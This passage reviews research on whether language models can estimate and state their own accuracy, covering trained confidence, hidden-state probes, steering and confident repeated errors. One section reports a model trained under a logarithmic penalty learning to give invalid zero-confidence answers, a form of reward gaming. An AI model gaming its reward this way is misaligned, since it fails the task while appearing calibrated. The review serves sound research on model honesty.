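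Kim and Moon used a partial correlation to isolate what is specific to a model. Suppose the other models' results suggest that a model should score 70% on charts and 50% on counting, but it scores 60% on both. The model is 10 points weaker than expected on charts and 10 points stronger on counting. The partial correlation measures whether the model's predictions deviate from the general pattern in the same directions as its scores. For stated predictions, it averaged +0.12, with an interval of −0.03 to +0.28. Blandfort and Pawar also obtained +0.12 for predictions based on the exact test questions, with a narrower interval of +0.05 to +0.20. They caution that such a remaining correlation could still reflect a general reading of the questions that the other models happened not to share.

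The probabilities the models assigned to their own answers were more informative. Kim and Moon had each model answer five questions of each kind, without telling it whether the answers were right, and averaged those probabilities. The partial correlation rose to +0.26. It was positive for 23 of the 26 open models analysed and for both proprietary models that provide probabilities, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra. Other models' answer probabilities did not reveal the same weaknesses.

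This result also affects how to read the small gains Li and colleagues found. Their baseline already includes the model's output probabilities, so comparing against it removes some model-specific information along with the effect of question difficulty.

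## Training models to predict their own accuracy on arithmetic

Training models to predict their own accuracy is one way to narrow the gap Kim and Moon found between what models' answer probabilities show and what the models predict about themselves. Two studies from 2022 tried this on arithmetic.

### GPT-3's confidence in its arithmetic

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to follow each answer with a confidence such as "61%". They wrote 21 kinds of arithmetic question and divided them into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the number format. They trained it mainly on addition and subtraction. GPT-3 answered 100 questions from each sub-task, and its accuracy on the sub-task became the label for all 100. If it got 19 right, they trained it to state 19% after all 100 answers, right or wrong.

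Lin and colleagues then tested GPT-3 on two unfamiliar sets of questions. One had questions with many right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, and the other had multiplication and division problems. The table gives each confidence measure's Brier score (lower is better).

| Source of the confidence | Many right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
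| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of the word "True" after the answer, after training | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Best constant from the training set | 0.341 | 0.153 |

The stated percentage did best on the first set, where token probabilities predict accuracy poorly because GPT-3 can spread its probability over dozens of valid primes, leaving each with a low probability. On multiplication and division, the stated percentage did no better than a constant prediction, and both measures based on token probabilities beat it.

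Lin and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3 had learned only simple rules, such as lower confidence for longer numbers. A classifier that used the number of digits, the operation and the number format scored 0.297 and 0.177, worse than GPT-3's percentages on both sets. But when GPT-3 stated its confidence in words instead of percentages, it scored 0.290 on the first set, barely better than the classifier.

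Even if GPT-3 clearly beat these rules, that would not show that it monitors individual answers, because the labels describe types of question. If the model solves one of two questions in a sub-task, the label for both is 50%. A model that learns the label perfectly gets a Brier score of 0.25 on the pair, while one that could tell its right answer from its wrong one would get 0. Lin and colleagues ended training after about 2,700 examples because further training on these labels had stopped improving the scores on individual questions.

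### Estimating "I know" for each question

Two months later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave each question its own label. For each one, they sampled 30 answers from a model and used the share that were correct as the probability that the model "knows" the answer. They then added an output to the model that gives a single number, and trained the whole network to predict this probability from the question alone. In early experiments, they also had the model write the probability as text, but saw no major gains.

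For the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, training on trivia alone gave an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic. Adding arithmetic, programming and story completion to the training raised it to 0.987. The Brier score improved much more, from 0.194 to 0.042. The version trained only on trivia therefore ranked the arithmetic questions well but gave badly calibrated probabilities. On GSM8K word problems, which neither version had seen in training, the AUROC was 0.624 after training on trivia and 0.752 after training on the broader mixture.

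The high figures for arithmetic may largely reflect difficulty, since the set mixes questions as different as 36 + 32 and 7,781 − 5,071.

Kadavath and colleagues raised this concern themselves and tested it on trivia with two 12-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training data. On questions that only one model answered correctly, that model's average estimate was about 5 to 7 percentage points higher than the other's. They also trained each model to predict the other's results. Both models predicted the first model's successes equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. In predicting the second model's successes, the second model scored 0.872 and the first scored 0.846. This fits Ashuach and colleagues' later finding that a model's own hidden states have only a small advantage on factual questions.

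### What later training changed

Later methods needed less data. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) report in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that a thousand graded answers are enough to train an estimator that outperforms the untrained alternatives they tested. Many of these estimators also worked for other models' answers, which again suggests that much of what they learn is not specific to one model.

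Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, returned to confidence stated as a number. They sampled answers from GPT-4.1-mini and measured how often the model gave its most common answer to each question. They labeled each of these answers with the accuracy of all answers given equally often. For example, if answers that the model gave 90% of the time were right only 60% of the time, their label was 60%.

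On GSM8K, this training raised the AUROC of the stated confidence from 0.53 to 0.76 and cut the average calibration error from 0.75 to 0.04. An error of 0.75 from overconfidence means that at most a quarter of the answers were right, so the model was presumably answering without written reasoning. Using the raw shares as labels, without converting them to accuracy, gave a similar AUROC of 0.79 but a calibration error of 0.37, because repetition greatly overstated how many answers were right.

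The gains were smaller on unfamiliar subjects. Across medical, legal and common-misconception questions, AUROC rose by only 0.05 on average, and calibration on the misconception questions got worse. Models that learned to rate single answers also did not reliably get better at choosing which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the two skills rely on separate routines, although training on both at once gave broader gains.

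Lin and colleagues had suggested reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and receives a numerical reward for each. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses this approach with the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and it is then p². The model therefore gains both from stating its confidence accurately and from choosing the answer most likely to be right.

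A logarithmic penalty also favours accurate confidence, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that it can reward deliberate failure. With natural logarithms and equal weights, the expected reward for an answer with accurately stated confidence is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

With the logarithmic penalty, a model that has a 0.4 chance of being right and reports that confidence honestly has an expected reward of −0.27. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a reward of 0, so it is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is below about 0.65. In a toy guessing task, the model that *Beyond Binary Rewards* trained with this penalty learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, which resulted in perfect calibration and zero accuracy. With the squared penalty, accuracy was 34.4% and the calibration error was 0.02.

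### Accuracy and output consistency

These studies mostly measure how accurate the trained confidence is. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what that confidence tracks. They trained ten open-weight models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering, using two existing collections of science and medical questions and a set of generated calculations.

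Each calculation is a sum, a difference or a product, such as 48,213 × 87, with four or ten answer options. When the answer is longer than two digits, all options have the same first and last digits, so a model can't find the right one by checking only those digits. The models had to choose an option without writing out any reasoning.

Yax and colleagues define accuracy on one question as the probability that the model gives to the right option. Output consistency measures how strongly the model concentrates its probability on one option, right or wrong:

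consistency = 1 − H / ln M

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of option i, M is the number of options and H is the entropy, which is largest when all options are equally likely. Suppose a model gives 97% to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others. Its accuracy is 0.01. The entropy is 0.030 from the favoured option plus 0.138 from the other three, or 0.168, and

consistency = 1 − 0.168 / 1.386 ≈ 0.88

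If the 97% went to the right option, consistency would still be 0.88, but accuracy would be 0.97. If every option got 25%, accuracy would be 0.25 and consistency 0. Consistency can therefore be high whether accuracy is high or low, so a predictor that tracks consistency assigns high confidence to wrong answers that the model gives consistently.

The researchers added a linear probe at the end of each network and small trainable adapters to its weights. The probe was trained to predict the original model's accuracy from the question and its options. The researchers left whole categories of questions out of the training set, including multiplication by a single digit for arithmetic.

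### What the trained confidence follows

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation (0.04) with their accuracy on the held-out questions. After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, averaged over models and datasets. The table shows how closely the predictions followed accuracy and consistency for one model, Qwen3.5-9B. The last two rows show the results after the researchers trained the model again with the probe halfway through the network.

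| Held-out questions, four options | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, probe at the end | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine, probe at the end | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, probe in the middle | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Medicine, probe in the middle | 0.76 | 0.88 |

On arithmetic, the predictions of the probe at the end of the network matched accuracy almost perfectly. On medical questions, they matched the model's consistency more closely than its accuracy. The probe never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate expected from guessing, even on the many questions where the model consistently chose the same wrong option and its accuracy was close to zero. Most of the other models showed the same difference between the two subjects.

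The rise from 0.04 to 0.73 reflects both training and a change in measurement, because Yax and colleagues used stated confidence before training and a probe afterwards. A probe can do much better than stated confidence even when the model is unchanged. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on trivia without further training and found an AUROC of 0.554 for stated confidence and 0.619 to 0.837 for probes at different positions. It is therefore unclear how much of the rise comes from training. The adapters also leave the network unable to answer questions, so the result is a separate predictor made from a copy of the model, and the model that answers has not learned to report its own accuracy.

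#### Distance from the training questions

Predictors trained on science or medicine gave ratings that tracked consistency on arithmetic questions, and predictors trained on arithmetic did the same on science and medicine questions, so arithmetic is not simply a subject that models assess well.

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training data. The held-out multiplications closely resemble the additions, subtractions and harder multiplications in the training set, whereas ophthalmology differs more from the medical subjects used for training. To test this, they used a separate model to turn each question into a vector and measured its average distance from the 100 nearest training questions. The greater the distance, the more the predicted confidence tended toward consistency rather than accuracy. The correlation was 0.49 for the probe at the end of the network,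 but only 0.07 for the one in the middle, whose predictions were rarely closer to accuracy at any distance.

The way the predictions changed during training fits this account. On science and medicine, they first followed how consistently the model answered, on both training and held-out questions. Later they followed accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but not on the held-out ones, so the predictors had learned how the model does on particular questions. Yax and colleagues compare the later predictions to those of an observer who has learned someone's record, and the earlier ones to those of a person reading their own state. They also argue that consistency is the best internal signal a model can have, since it may give a wrong answer as consistently as a right one.

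The near-perfect result on arithmetic has other possible explanations. With 108,000 training questions, the predictor could learn how accuracy depends on the operation and the number of digits, as the simple classifier did for GPT-3. It could also learn to multiply better than the original model, which would help because the training target is the probability of the right option. The old objection to probes, that they may do the task themselves, is stronger here because the adapters also change the network. Training a classifier on only the operation and the number of digits, and testing whether the adapted network can pick out the right option, would help separate these explanations.

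### Confident mistakes that repeat

A predictor that relies on how consistently a model answers fails on mistakes the model makes every time, such as Qwen 2.5-32B's fixed wrong counts for eleven-item lists. If the model gives 12 a probability of 97%, a predictor trained on very different questions would tend to rate the answer as reliable because it is so consistent. Training the predictor on lists of similar length could correct this, but that requires graded examples of the failure, and those examples alone would show that the model miscounts eleven items.

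In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the problem on trivia and science questions. They sampled 15 answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied across samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The table gives the AUROC for separating each kind of error from correct answers, for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

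| Detector | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| The model judges its own answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a probe on another model's hidden states | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Agreement among a model's answers is slightly worse than guessing at detecting self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer. This is expected if repetition is the only evidence. The model's hidden states still contain useful information about these errors, but less than about errors that vary from one answer to the next.

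The second model helps because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A second model may also help with list counting, where models also have distinctive error patterns, but Tan and colleagues did not test this. It would help less if both models tended to give even numbers.

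Low consistency can also be misleading. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models solved harder programming problems but often gave a variety of correct programs, so the entropy of their answers became a worse guide to success. Entropy has the same weakness on arithmetic questions with many valid answers. But each of Yax and colleagues' questions has only one correct option, so spreading probability over several options always lowers accuracy.

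### Training the statement itself

Cacioli tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state, in a single reply, a confidence that matched how often it was right across ten sampled answers. He registered the plan before the evaluation. For each of 2,000 trivia questions, he sampled ten answers and converted the number of correct ones into a target confidence from 5% to 95%. The paper calls this target self-consistency, but it measures accuracy over repeated attempts, so ten identical wrong answers get a target of 5% even though they agree perfectly.

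The planned version failed. To avoid training the model on wrong answers, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right. Nearly all of these questions had high confidence targets, so the model had almost no examples of when to state low confidence. After training, the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points.

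He then trained on all 2,000 questions, a change he had not registered in advance. On new trivia questions, the AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control with the targets shuffled among questions stayed at 0.501. The model now stated 5% or 95% in almost every case, about equally often. With only two ratings, AUROC is the average of the share of right answers rated high and the share of wrong answers rated low, and both were about 77%. The model rarely stated intermediate values because few of its training targets were intermediate. It had got 85% of the training questions either right all ten times or wrong all ten times.

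Accuracy again fell alongside this gain, from 57.2% to 49.7%. AUROC was only 0.616 on a broad set of exam questions not included in training. On trivia, the best probe on the untrained model still scored higher, at 0.837, than the trained model's stated confidence, although the probe read the hidden state after the answer.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) instead measure whether a model's stated confidence matches the consistency of its sampled answers, whether or not those answers are right. They call a match faithful and score faithfulness from 0 to 1.

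In their method, the model answers a question and states its confidence in each sentence. It then predicts what share of these ratings, F, will match the sampled consistency. The quality of that prediction is

Z = 1 − (F predicted − F measured)²

If the measured share is 0.8, Z is 0.75 when the model predicted 0.3 and 1 when it predicted 0.8. When an answer's ratings are more faithful than the average for its group of sampled answers, the method multiplies the faithfulness part of the training signal by 1 + Z. The reward also includes correctness and ordinary calibration.

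Training on 2,000 factual questions raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score over ten datasets from 0.60 to 0.84, and Qwen3-8B's from 0.54 to 0.83. With ordinary reinforcement learning, without the extra factor, the models averaged 0.77 and 0.51. The improvement carried over to MATH, where Llama's score rose from 0.48 to 0.84. GPT-5 averaged 0.61 with a prompt designed to elicit faithful confidence.

A model can score high without warning users of its errors. For example, a model that always counts eleven items as twelve and states 100% confidence is perfectly faithful by this measure. Liu and colleagues also report a Brier score for how well the consistency of a model's answers matches their correctness. Qwen's score was better with the extra factor than without it (0.19 against 0.26), but Llama's was worse (0.26 against 0.20).

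## Whether stated confidence follows the internal signal

A model computes its stated confidence from its hidden states, regardless of how it was trained. The stated confidence follows the internal correctness signal if it rises and falls with that signal across items and also changes when a researcher alters the signal while keeping the question and answer the same.

Meeting the first condition isn't enough, because the probe and the stated confidence could both be tracking only the difficulty of the problem. Interventions can also be misleading, because researchers can usually change the stated confidence by editing some hidden state. The edit is relevant only if that state separates right answers from wrong ones.

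### Planted errors in arithmetic

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, measured both a probe's output and stated confidence on the same arithmetic problems. No one seems to have done this for counting, sorting or anagrams. They generated 500 problems with two to four steps. In 900 altered versions, a program replaced the answer to one step with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10.

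Suppose a problem asks how many pens are in 12 boxes of 5, and then asks for a quarter of that number. In the altered version, the conversation already gives the first answer as 600 instead of 60. A model that uses the 600 answers 150, while one that corrects the error can still answer 15.

The researchers tested five configurations of Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, including one that reasons before answering. In all five, a linear probe distinguished altered conversations from unaltered ones with an AUROC above 0.98. The same probe was close to chance at predicting which altered problems would end in a wrong answer. When the models had to rate their confidence, they used only two values, and their answers were wrong about equally often at each.

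Goel and colleagues describe this as knowing but not saying, but their probe learned to detect planted errors rather than to predict failures. A different direction in the hidden states might have predicted failures better. They also collected ratings only on altered problems, so the ratings can't show whether confidence drops when an error is present. Neither measure predicted the models' failures, so the experiment found no correctness signal that the stated confidence could have followed.

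Some of the probe's success may come from detecting numbers that look unusual. Its AUROC jumps by about 0.4 after a single layer, and one layer can copy information from earlier digits to later positions but is unlikely to check a calculation. The probe still worked on kinds of error left out of its training, so it had not just learned to detect one kind of unusual number.

### When the model forms its rating

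A model could work out its confidence only when asked, or it could form an assessment around the time it answers, keep it in its hidden states and later use it to produce its stated confidence. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these two accounts in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly with Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. Their prompt contains, in order, a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, a request to rate the answer and a final colon.

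The hidden state at the line break depends only on that token and earlier ones, none of which mention a rating. If changing the model's confidence there alters the later rating, some assessment must have existed before the request.

The researchers first used steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a hidden state. They computed the direction by subtracting the average state in 25 trials with very low confidence from the average in 25 highly confident trials. Adding this direction at the line break raised the rating and subtracting it lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token just after the line break.

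Replacing the answer's tokens with averages from other trials pushed the ratings down to the lowest class. Restoring the original state at the line break alone recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's state recovered none.

A restored state might carry only the content of the answer, without an assessment of it. To test this, the researchers moved line-break states between trials with different questions. Moving a state from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one lowered the confidence rating, and moving one in the other direction raised it. Both effects were larger than when states were moved between trials with similar ratings, so the transferred states carried information about confidence.

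Finally, they used a shorter prompt and blocked attention between particular tokens. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question or the answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than in a control. Blocking its attention to the line break changed up to 21%, as one would expect if the colon retrieves a stored assessment.

The stored assessment is probably not the only source of the rating. In the longer prompt, blocking the colon from attending to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information also travels through the 100-plus instruction tokens between them. When no later token could attend to the last token of the answer, 50% of the ratings changed. When only the line break could attend to it, 20% changed. Some of this remaining effect could come from computation in the instruction tokens after the request for a rating appears. Kumaran and colleagues describe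 retrieval as the dominant route but not the only one.

The experiments also do not show that the signal the model stores represents correctness. The steering direction came only from questions that Gemma had answered correctly, so it separates confident correct answers from hesitant ones. The exchanges also compared trials by stated confidence, not correctness. The rating did predict correctness fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.71, versus 0.75 for the average probability of the answer's tokens.

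Most of this evidence concerns factual recall, but the restoring and exchange experiments also worked on BigMath, a set of mathematics problems of which Gemma solved 40%. This makes it plausible that models also store an assessment of their answer after responding to a sum or an anagram. If a model answers "farm" for "ormf", that assessment might come from comparing the letters, or merely from "farm" being a common word. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model tested on trivia, information about confidence was spread across the written reasoning, and disrupting the line break alone had no effect on the rating. When a model counts by numbering items in writing, information about its confidence may therefore also be spread across the text.

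### Two kinds of confidence in one hidden state

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a single hidden state reveals about a model's stated confidence, its answer probabilities and whether its answer is correct. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B four-option questions made from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and probed the hidden state at the last token before the answer. They also computed the model's calibrated confidence, which is the probability it gives to its chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions.

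Linear probes on the hidden state explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in calibrated confidence. Most of this information was specific to one measure. The hidden state explained 27 percentage points of the variation in stated confidence beyond what calibrated confidence could explain, and 45 points of the variation in calibrated confidence beyond what stated confidence could explain.

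A probe for correctness reached an AUROC of only 0.59 on the same states, slightly below the 0.62 of calibrated confidence. So on these questions, the states contained little information about correctness that the stated confidence could have reflected. This may not hold for easily checked tasks, where models rarely fail because they lack knowledge.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found a much stronger signal. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on math problems from MATH and on three sets of knowledge questions. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and trained a probe to predict the share that were right. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual share. Another probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances of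 being right without solving the problem.

The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 at every layer, so they are almost as unrelated as random directions. Garcia's count directions and digit rows are similarly unrelated to each other.

That doesn't by itself mean that the readings are unrelated. If w₁ and w₂ are the two directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, the correlation between the readings is

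r = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Suppose one probe reads only the first number in the hidden state and the other reads only the second, so their directions are perpendicular. If the two numbers correlate at 0.8 across questions, so do the readings, and the stated confidence would still rise and fall with accuracy.

Miao and Ungar therefore compared sets of directions for each quantity. They combined five directions for accuracy and five for stated confidence so that the two combinations correlated as highly as possible. The correlation was at most 0.40, and in most layers it was 0.23 to 0.36. Removing ten directions for accuracy left at least 96% of the probe's ability to predict stated confidence. These tests support their claim that the two signals are largely separate much better than the cosine does.

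The accuracy signal may again mostly reflect problem difficulty, which varies widely in MATH. If so, a model whose stated confidence doesn't follow the signal is failing to report that a problem looks hard, rather than that its own attempt is going wrong.

Miao and Ungar also report that reasoning disrupts stated confidence. They compared two directions in the model's hidden states, one from low to high accuracy and the other from low to high stated confidence. When the model only rated its chances, the cosine between these directions reached +0.26 at one layer. When it had to rate its chances and solve the problem in one reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. But the combined prompt asks for the rating first, and they recorded the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The reasoning therefore can't have caused the reversal, though the instruction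 to do both tasks may have.

### Correcting the stated number

Miao and Ungar then steered the models' stated confidence. To find a steering direction, they varied the instructions about how cautious or assured each model's rating should be, and compared the hidden states behind high and low ratings of the same question. Steering along this direction moved Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence on MATH from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. A direction learned on MATH also worked on the knowledge questions, though it had only a small effect on Qwen.

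They used this control to correct the ratings. For each problem, the accuracy probe estimated the model's chance of success, and a program chose the steering strength that would on average produce a rating equal to that estimate. The table gives the results on MATH, in percentage points. The last two columns show the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers.

| Model | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Average distance before | Average distance after |
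|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 20.2 | 10.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 40.0 | 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 36.9 | 11.8 |

As with the addition detectors, an outside program connects the probe's estimate to the stated confidence. The experiment shows that steering can control the stated number, but it doesn't show that the model's own rating is based on the probe's estimate.

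The low calibration errors are also weak evidence that the new ratings distinguish between problems, since a constant rating can be perfectly calibrated. The average distance is a better test, but Miao and Ungar don't compare it with the distance a constant rating would give.

#### Components that raise confidence in wrong answers

Zhao, He and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that inflate its confidence ratings in *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026). They asked Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B factual questions and had the models rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they made a second version of the conversation with the right answer in its place. They selected the cases where this replacement sharply lowered the model's preference for high ratings over low ones, and traced which components produced the difference.

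Most of the effect came from a small set of MLPs and attention heads in the middle and late layers. Cutting 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings. At least eight of the ten most important components recurred across datasets.

The researchers then changed the output of the top ten components on all questions, including those the models had answered correctly. One method replaced each output with its average from the conversations containing the right answer. The other, steering, subtracted part of the difference between the two versions. The table shows the calibration error on a scale from 0 to 1, using the best steering strength for each case. PopQA contains open-ended factual questions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions.

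| Model and questions | Unchanged | Outputs replaced | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 |

Llama's error of 0.018 on PopQA could come from an almost constant rating rather than a near-perfect repair. If a fifth of the answers are right, a model that always states 20% has no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The altered Llama's Brier score was 0.161. Zhao and colleagues did not measure AUROC, which would show how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. Platt scaling, which only rescales the finished ratings using graded examples, reached an error of 0.008 on a similar test, so good calibration doesn't require changing the model's computation.

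Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, gives another clear example of stated confidence that looks well calibrated but doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. On clean photographs of food, Qwen2-VL-2B almost always stated about 90% confidence and was right 99% of the time, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49, which is about chance.

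In a control experiment that shows more about what the components respond to, Zhao and colleagues replaced the model's wrong answers with four kinds of substitute. For example, one question asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model had answered "architect". The right-hand column gives Qwen2.5-3B's average change in preference for high ratings across all such questions.

| Substitute | Example | Average change |
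|---|---|---|
| Right answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Same meaning as the right answer | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

All four substitutes lowered confidence by about the same amount. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the components raise confidence in whatever answer the model gives, largely regardless of whether it is right.

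A model whose stored information was wrong would behave the same way, though. If that information points to "architect", then "politician" should look as wrong as "priest". The researchers had also selected questions on which the right answer lowered the model's confidence. On other questions the right answer raised it, and the ten most important components were entirely different, so some part of the stated confidence does respond to right answers.

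These questions all test factual recall. The same substitution would reveal more on an anagram, because the model could check every substitute against the prompt. For example, a model might unscramble "ormf" as "farm". If replacing that with the correct answer, "form", lowered the model's stated confidence as much as replacing it with "fork", missing knowledge could not explain the drop.

### Commitment to an answer

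The abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether confidence affects what a model does. When Gemma could decline to answer, it did so on 28.2% of the questions. The researchers then steered it along a direction from low to high confidence. It declined 66.5% of the time at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. In all four models tested, both stated and calibrated confidence helped predict when the model would decline, even though stated confidence was the poorer guide to correctness.

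The steering effect is large, but part of it follows from how the researchers chose the direction. They defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and that of the option to decline, so steering towards low confidence directly favours declining.

It also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemma was right on 59.2% of the questions it still answered under the strongest low-confidence steering, and on 53.7% of those it answered under the strongest high-confidence steering. If steering did not change the answers themselves, its accuracy on the questions that made the difference was

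(0.930 × 0.537 − 0.335 × 0.592) / 0.595 = 0.506

Steering thus made the model withhold answers that were right about half the time and keep answers that were right only slightly more often.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asks whether stated confidence is an estimate of correctness at all. A model answers a question and rates its confidence. Later, it sees its answer again and decides whether to give it to a user or say it doesn't know. Kumaran measured how well the rating predicted the later decision and how well it predicted correctness, then subtracted the second AUROC from the first.

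For four models answering without reasoning, the median gap was 0.13 for stated confidence and 0.02 for calibrated token probabilities. For four reasoning models, stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, with a median gap of 0.16. The tests covered factual recall and difficult exam questions, including science and mathematics, but not counting, sorting or anagrams.

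A gap of this size can arise even if the rating reflects only an accurate estimate of the chance that an answer is right. Suppose a model gives ratings of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% equally often, each rating matches the share of answers that are right, and the model withholds every answer rated below 50%. The rating then predicts the decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Its AUROC for correctness is 0.25 lower, at 0.75, because some answers with high ratings are wrong and some with low ratings are right.

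Kumaran therefore removed the part of the stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the four models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the later decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and predict neither.

That holds only if the noise doesn't also affect the decision. If a model misjudges an answer, and the misjudgment affects both its rating and its later choice, the remainder will predict the choice but not correctness, as Kumaran found. The test can't distinguish a readiness to stand by an answer from a mistaken but stable estimate that the answer is right.

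The hidden states show the same pattern. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe applied just after the answer, before the model had seen the request to decide, predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached 0.66, and the two probes' directions were perpendicular. Before the model had produced its answer, the AUROC was 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness. Most of the information about the decision thus emerges with the answer, which fits the account in which the model forms an assessment at that point and stores it.

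Steering experiments support a link between a model's stated confidence and its decision whether to answer. Kumaran took the direction for stated confidence and removed the part it shared with the direction for token probabilities. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence along the remaining direction made it withhold more answers. In Gemma 3, the two original directions overlapped too much for this test.

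### Poor reporting or a poor signal?

Miao and Ungar argue that models contain a good estimate of their own accuracy but fail to report it. Cacioli draws the same conclusion from small models that state near-maximum confidence on over 90% of questions, even though probes can estimate their accuracy much better. Bhattacharyya and colleagues find that effort ratings often predict failure better than confidence ratings, which also fits this view because it suggests that asking for confidence elicits less than the model could report.

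Kumaran, by contrast, interprets the stated number as one that does reflect an internal state, but that state is the model's readiness to stand by its answer rather than the answer's correctness. If this is right, improving how models report their confidence would not be enough. Training would have to make that readiness depend more closely on whether the answer is correct.

Some results fit neither view well, because the hidden states held little information about correctness. In Gemma 4, the correctness probe scored 0.66, about what Kumaran obtained by combining stated confidence with token probabilities, so the probe found almost nothing about correctness that the model's outputs didn't already show. In the abstention study, the hidden states did no better than the answer probabilities.

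The contrast between these results may largely reflect differences in the models and questions used. Probes did well on MATH, where difficulty is visible in the problem, and on ordinary trivia. They did poorly on SimpleQA, where the questions were hard and each came with a plausible wrong option. A model may have a strong internal signal on one task and almost none on another, so poor reporting can be the correct explanation on some tasks and a poor signal on others.

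Ferdous's results show such a change within one model. When glare made Qwen2-VL-2B misidentify 13 of 100 dishes, its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.69 for its stated confidence. In severe darkness, it misidentified 78 of 100, and the AUROC was 0.62 for token probabilities and 0.68 for stated confidence. The internal signal was better only when the model was mostly right. Token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.92 on the clean photographs, but this is almost no evidence because the model made only one error on them.

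Probes for correctness may depend more on the model's commitment to an answer than the dispute assumes. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on a model's first answers to factual questions and applied it unchanged as the conversation continued. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept. Similarly, Lu found that correctness probes tended to follow the model's own verdicts when those verdicts were wrong. If probes and stated confidence both partly reflect the model's commitment to an answer, their agreement is weak evidence that either tracks the truth.

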